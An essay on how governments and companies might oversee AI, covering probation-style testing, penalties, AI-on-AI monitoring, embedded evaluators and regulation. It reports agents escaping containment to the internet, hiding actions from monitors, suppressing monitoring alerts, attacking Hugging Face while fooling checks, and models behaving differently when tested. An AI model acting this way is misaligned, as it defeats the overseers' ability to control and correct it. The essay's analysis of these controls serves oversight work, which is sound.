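Governments will find it easier to control AI companies before becoming dependent on them. Most proposed controls come from older institutions. Danzig wants to supervise AI systems as an office supervises its junior staff, California has taken a developer to court, and two companies have given outside evaluators access. Such controls worked on officials and firms under particular conditions. For example, a fine deters only those who care about losing the money.

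### Supervising AI like a junior official

Danzig proposes overseeing AI the way an office oversees a new recruit. The office trains and tests her, puts her on probation, reviews her files, and gives her harder cases or takes them away depending on how she does. Overseers of AI would likewise keep reviewing what it has done and never regard its approval as final. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, approve it, and afterwards check mainly for wear, which Danzig thinks is the wrong approach to a system that changes and meets situations nobody foresaw.

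Probation is effective for a recruit partly because she works slowly enough for a supervisor to notice a problem early. If an AI model completes 3,000 trial tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of completing them all without a failure, and that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. At the same confidence level, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

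A clerk who handles 20 cases a day would need 150 working days to build up the same record. If she made mistakes at the highest rate consistent with that record, she would make one every 50 working days. At the same rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

An office could reduce this risk by expanding the model's authority in steps. Suppose the office will accept one failure a day. After 3,000 clean trials, it lets the model do 1,000 tasks a day. If staff check every one and find nothing wrong, the office has 4,000 clean results and can allow about 1,333 tasks the next day. The daily allowance grows by a third each day and reaches a million tasks after about 24 days. By then the staff have checked about three million tasks. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,300 people working eight hours a day.

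In practice the office would probably check a sample. If staff checked 3,000 random tasks out of a million each day, they would have a 95% chance of catching a fault on a day when it occurred 1,000 times, but only a 3% chance if it occurred ten times. Sampling is good enough for misfiled expense claims, but not for a rare failure that could shut down a hospital.

The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the real work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards, and 3,000 clean expense claims are weak evidence of how it would negotiate a contract. When the developer replaces the model, most of the record stops applying. However, all copies of a model share one record, so the office does not have to put each of them on probation, and it can correct a fault in every copy at once.

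OpenAI has tried something like Danzig's method on itself. In September 2026, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and tightened its security. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI withdrew its models' authority after a bad experience and restored it after a repair, but it alone decided when to do each.

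A supervisor also needs complete records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

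### Who needs to understand the system?

Danzig separates four roles that people play in relation to an AI system, because he thinks only some of them require transparency.

- A **subject** is someone the system assesses, such as an applicant for a licence.
- A **user** employs the system as a tool, much as a driver uses an automatic gearbox.
- A **partner** shares a decision with it. In Danzig's example, a machine identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and an officer decides whether to fire, taking into account matters outside the machine's data, such as whether the country is at war.
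- An **overseer**, such as a regulator, has to judge whether the system is safe for society as a whole.

Danzig thinks ordinary users of AI will not know or care how it works, just as most drivers do not know or care how a gearbox works. An officer who works with the machine needs to know more, including what data it used and that its answer is only a probability. Danzig would give such partners extra training, just as pilots get more than drivers. He argues that a person and a machine together usually do better than either alone, and that an enemy would have to deceive both. He does not claim that people make fewer mistakes than machines. The argument holds only if the officer has the time and confidence to disagree with the machine.

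Overseers need the most transparency, because they are looking for faults that everyone else has missed. Danzig writes that "distrust is an imperative for oversight". He also doubts that overseers will ever understand AI systems completely. Security experts still miss flaws in ordinary software, even though they can in principle read every line.

Danzig thinks people subject to a system care less about how it works than about whether it understands them. A caller gets angry with an automated telephone menu because none of the options fits her problem. A system that understood her better would need more information about her. That would leave her with less privacy, and the system could use the information to manipulate her.

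He underrates how often subjects need reasons. The Dutch tax authority wrongly told some parents to repay childcare benefit, and a parent could not easily contest the demand without knowing what she had supposedly done. Overseers also learn about faults from such complaints. But the parent needed only the reason for the decision in her own case, such as a mismatch between the hours she had claimed and the hours her nursery had reported. An agency can often give such a reason without explaining how its model works, but the reason has to be the real one.

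### Penalties need someone who minds them

Officials and managers fear fines, dismissal and prison. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and nobody knows how to make the threat of shutdown deter it as prison deters a person. Developers can lower a model's score during training when it misbehaves, but this changes how the model behaves in future, which is more like changing an official's character than threatening him. This is better than deterrence when it works, because nobody has to catch the next offence, but scoring that misses hidden cheating can teach the model to conceal it.

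The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July responded to the prospect of being checked by trying to fool the check. For now, penalties have to fall on the people and companies that build and run AI systems.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety and rejects talk of "rogue AI systems run amok". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

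The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That might affect its behaviour more than a fixed penalty would.

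Federal agencies are considering penalties too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force's report is due within 120 days.

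*The Third Artificial Intelligence* is too pessimistic about restraining companies that seek profit. It argues that society should worry less about supervising individual AI systems and more about what markets reward, because companies do what investors want and attempts to restrain them will fail unless the economy pursues a different goal. But the Staffordshire potteries were still trying to make a profit after Parliament limited child labour, and the law stopped any of them from undercutting the others by employing more children. A penalty can work in the same way if it costs more than the offence earns and applies to every competitor.

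A fine cannot cover a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Penalties on individuals can deter some people who would not mind bankrupting the company. A law based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule for company accounts could require a named executive to certify that an AI model had passed its safety tests, which would give the executive a reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

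### Rivals that might cooperate

Parliament restrained the East India Company partly because many MPs distrusted the Company and its money. Dividing power works when the people on each side want different things, or at least make different mistakes. Developers can divide power in a similar way by using one AI model to monitor another.

Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of an agent's forbidden actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if they share a blind spot that covers 2% of forbidden actions, at least 2% will get past all three, twenty times as many. Copies of one model will probably share many blind spots, and they may also help each other, as the July agents did without any reward.

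Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested one solution in 2023. They had GPT-4 write programs, some of which it sabotaged, and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to pick out the most suspicious ones for people to inspect. They trusted GPT-3.5 because it was probably too weak to plot against them. Mao similarly relied on his bodyguards, who knew less about agriculture than his officials did but had less reason to deceive him. But as models improve, a monitor weak enough to trust may no longer be able to assess their work.

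An agent may also try to disable its monitor. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's lawsuit cites an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Developers need to keep monitoring systems out of an agent's reach for the same reason that an office would not let a clerk edit her supervisor's notes.

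Competition gives an AI company good reason to publicise a rival's failures, but it also gives the company reason to release its own model first. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else has already released such models. This change resembles the potters' problem, because Anthropic would lose business by holding back alone and such models would still be on the market.

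Rival governments have been more useful so far. The White House prefers to let companies regulate themselves, but California sued anyway. A company that wins over one government still has to deal with the others, unless they all come to depend on it.

### Limiting what AI can find out

If data gives these systems their power, as Danzig argues, one way to limit AI is to restrict the data that organisations hold about people. The European Union already allows organisations to collect personal data only for a stated purpose and generally forbids them to reuse it for an incompatible one. Its AI Act also bans companies from building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

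Such laws are most useful against people who want to find or punish particular individuals. They would have less effect on a system that persuades strangers with general arguments, since it doesn't need personal records about them. They also do not easily remove what a model has already learned, because deleting a fact from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a table.

Danzig calls for public investment in collecting and sharing data, and he regrets that American companies and government agencies keep so much of it from one another. Sharing would help regulators, but it would also help an official who wanted to identify critics. The danger depends largely on who may search the combined records and for what purpose.

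A developer can also restrict what a system can reach while it is running. An agent without access to staff records cannot blackmail anyone with them, however capable it is. After the September incident, OpenAI blocked internet access for its training systems and had teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

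Such a restriction therefore needs repeated testing. The restriction also makes the product less useful, since an assistant that cannot read a customer's email cannot answer it. Companies will face commercial pressure to give agents more access as greater capability makes that access more dangerous.

### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors need expertise, access and independence, and somebody has to act on what they find. Companies' accounts also follow common rules, so two auditors can check the same figures against the same standards. AI evaluators have only recently begun to develop such rules.

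In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding. This kind of gap in knowledge is behind every principal-agent problem.

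NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, at the lowest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms of the four, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plans.

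| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who controls what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow cuts, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
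| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people for four months) | Selected models, training records and test results, and approved members of staff | Apollo, though OpenAI can ask it to cut confidential information, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could tell. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the research company Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training.

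These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the evaluators seem allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's team can speak to.

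Conversations with staff are valuable because investigators learn from them where to look. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This right is useful because a reader who learns that evidence is missing will trust the conclusion less.

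Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access and compares them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of experience. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

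Bank examiners also work for a government that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings. But legal power does not help much if officials use it slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat likewise used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. A public agency could assign AI evaluators in the same way and have a second group repeat some of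 their tests, though there are still few qualified evaluators.

### Who can make a company stop?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: safeguards that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor hired by the company, and a committee of independent board members that can insist on repairs.

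The layers resemble the controls on a listed company's accounts, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

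Illinois has made audits a legal duty under SB 315, while similar laws in California and New York mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. A company cannot cancel a legally required audit when it becomes inconvenient, but the audit's value still depends on the standards it applies.

The European Union has broader powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, test the models and have a dangerous one withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

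In June 2026, Amodei called for a US agency that could block or withdraw models. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test every leading model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that would make the other three worse. He would pattern the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it.

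Aviation shows both what such an agency can achieve and how it can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, since most of the experts work for the companies it would regulate. It would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, a problem aviation regulators don't have.

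### Less time to learn

Danzig thinks AI will need supervision as demanding as that of armies and civil services, but with much less time to develop it. Meanwhile, AI will be changing the agencies that are supposed to control it. Several agencies may claim authority over the same systems, and early rules may provoke a backlash.

The first responses to the Hugging Face attack came quickly by historical standards. The AI companies voluntarily promised to hire auditors by a deadline less than six months after the attack, whereas Congress took eight months to pass a law after Enron's bankruptcy. But making a voluntary promise is much easier than passing a law, and OpenAI had another containment failure before the companies made theirs.

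Slowing AI development would give regulators more time. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for the ability to control the pace of development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A company can slow down alone for a few days, as OpenAI did in September, but a longer pause would let its competitors overtake it unless they stopped too. The companies would also need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

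Governments could use the time to train people. Danzig compares current priorities to spending tons on developing technology, pounds on training its users, and ounces on the people who will regulate it. New auditors can learn accounting from people who have practised it for decades, but METR's team at Anthropic began work only in October 2026. If developers keep replacing their models every few months, the team will have to learn how to inspect each new one while it is in use.
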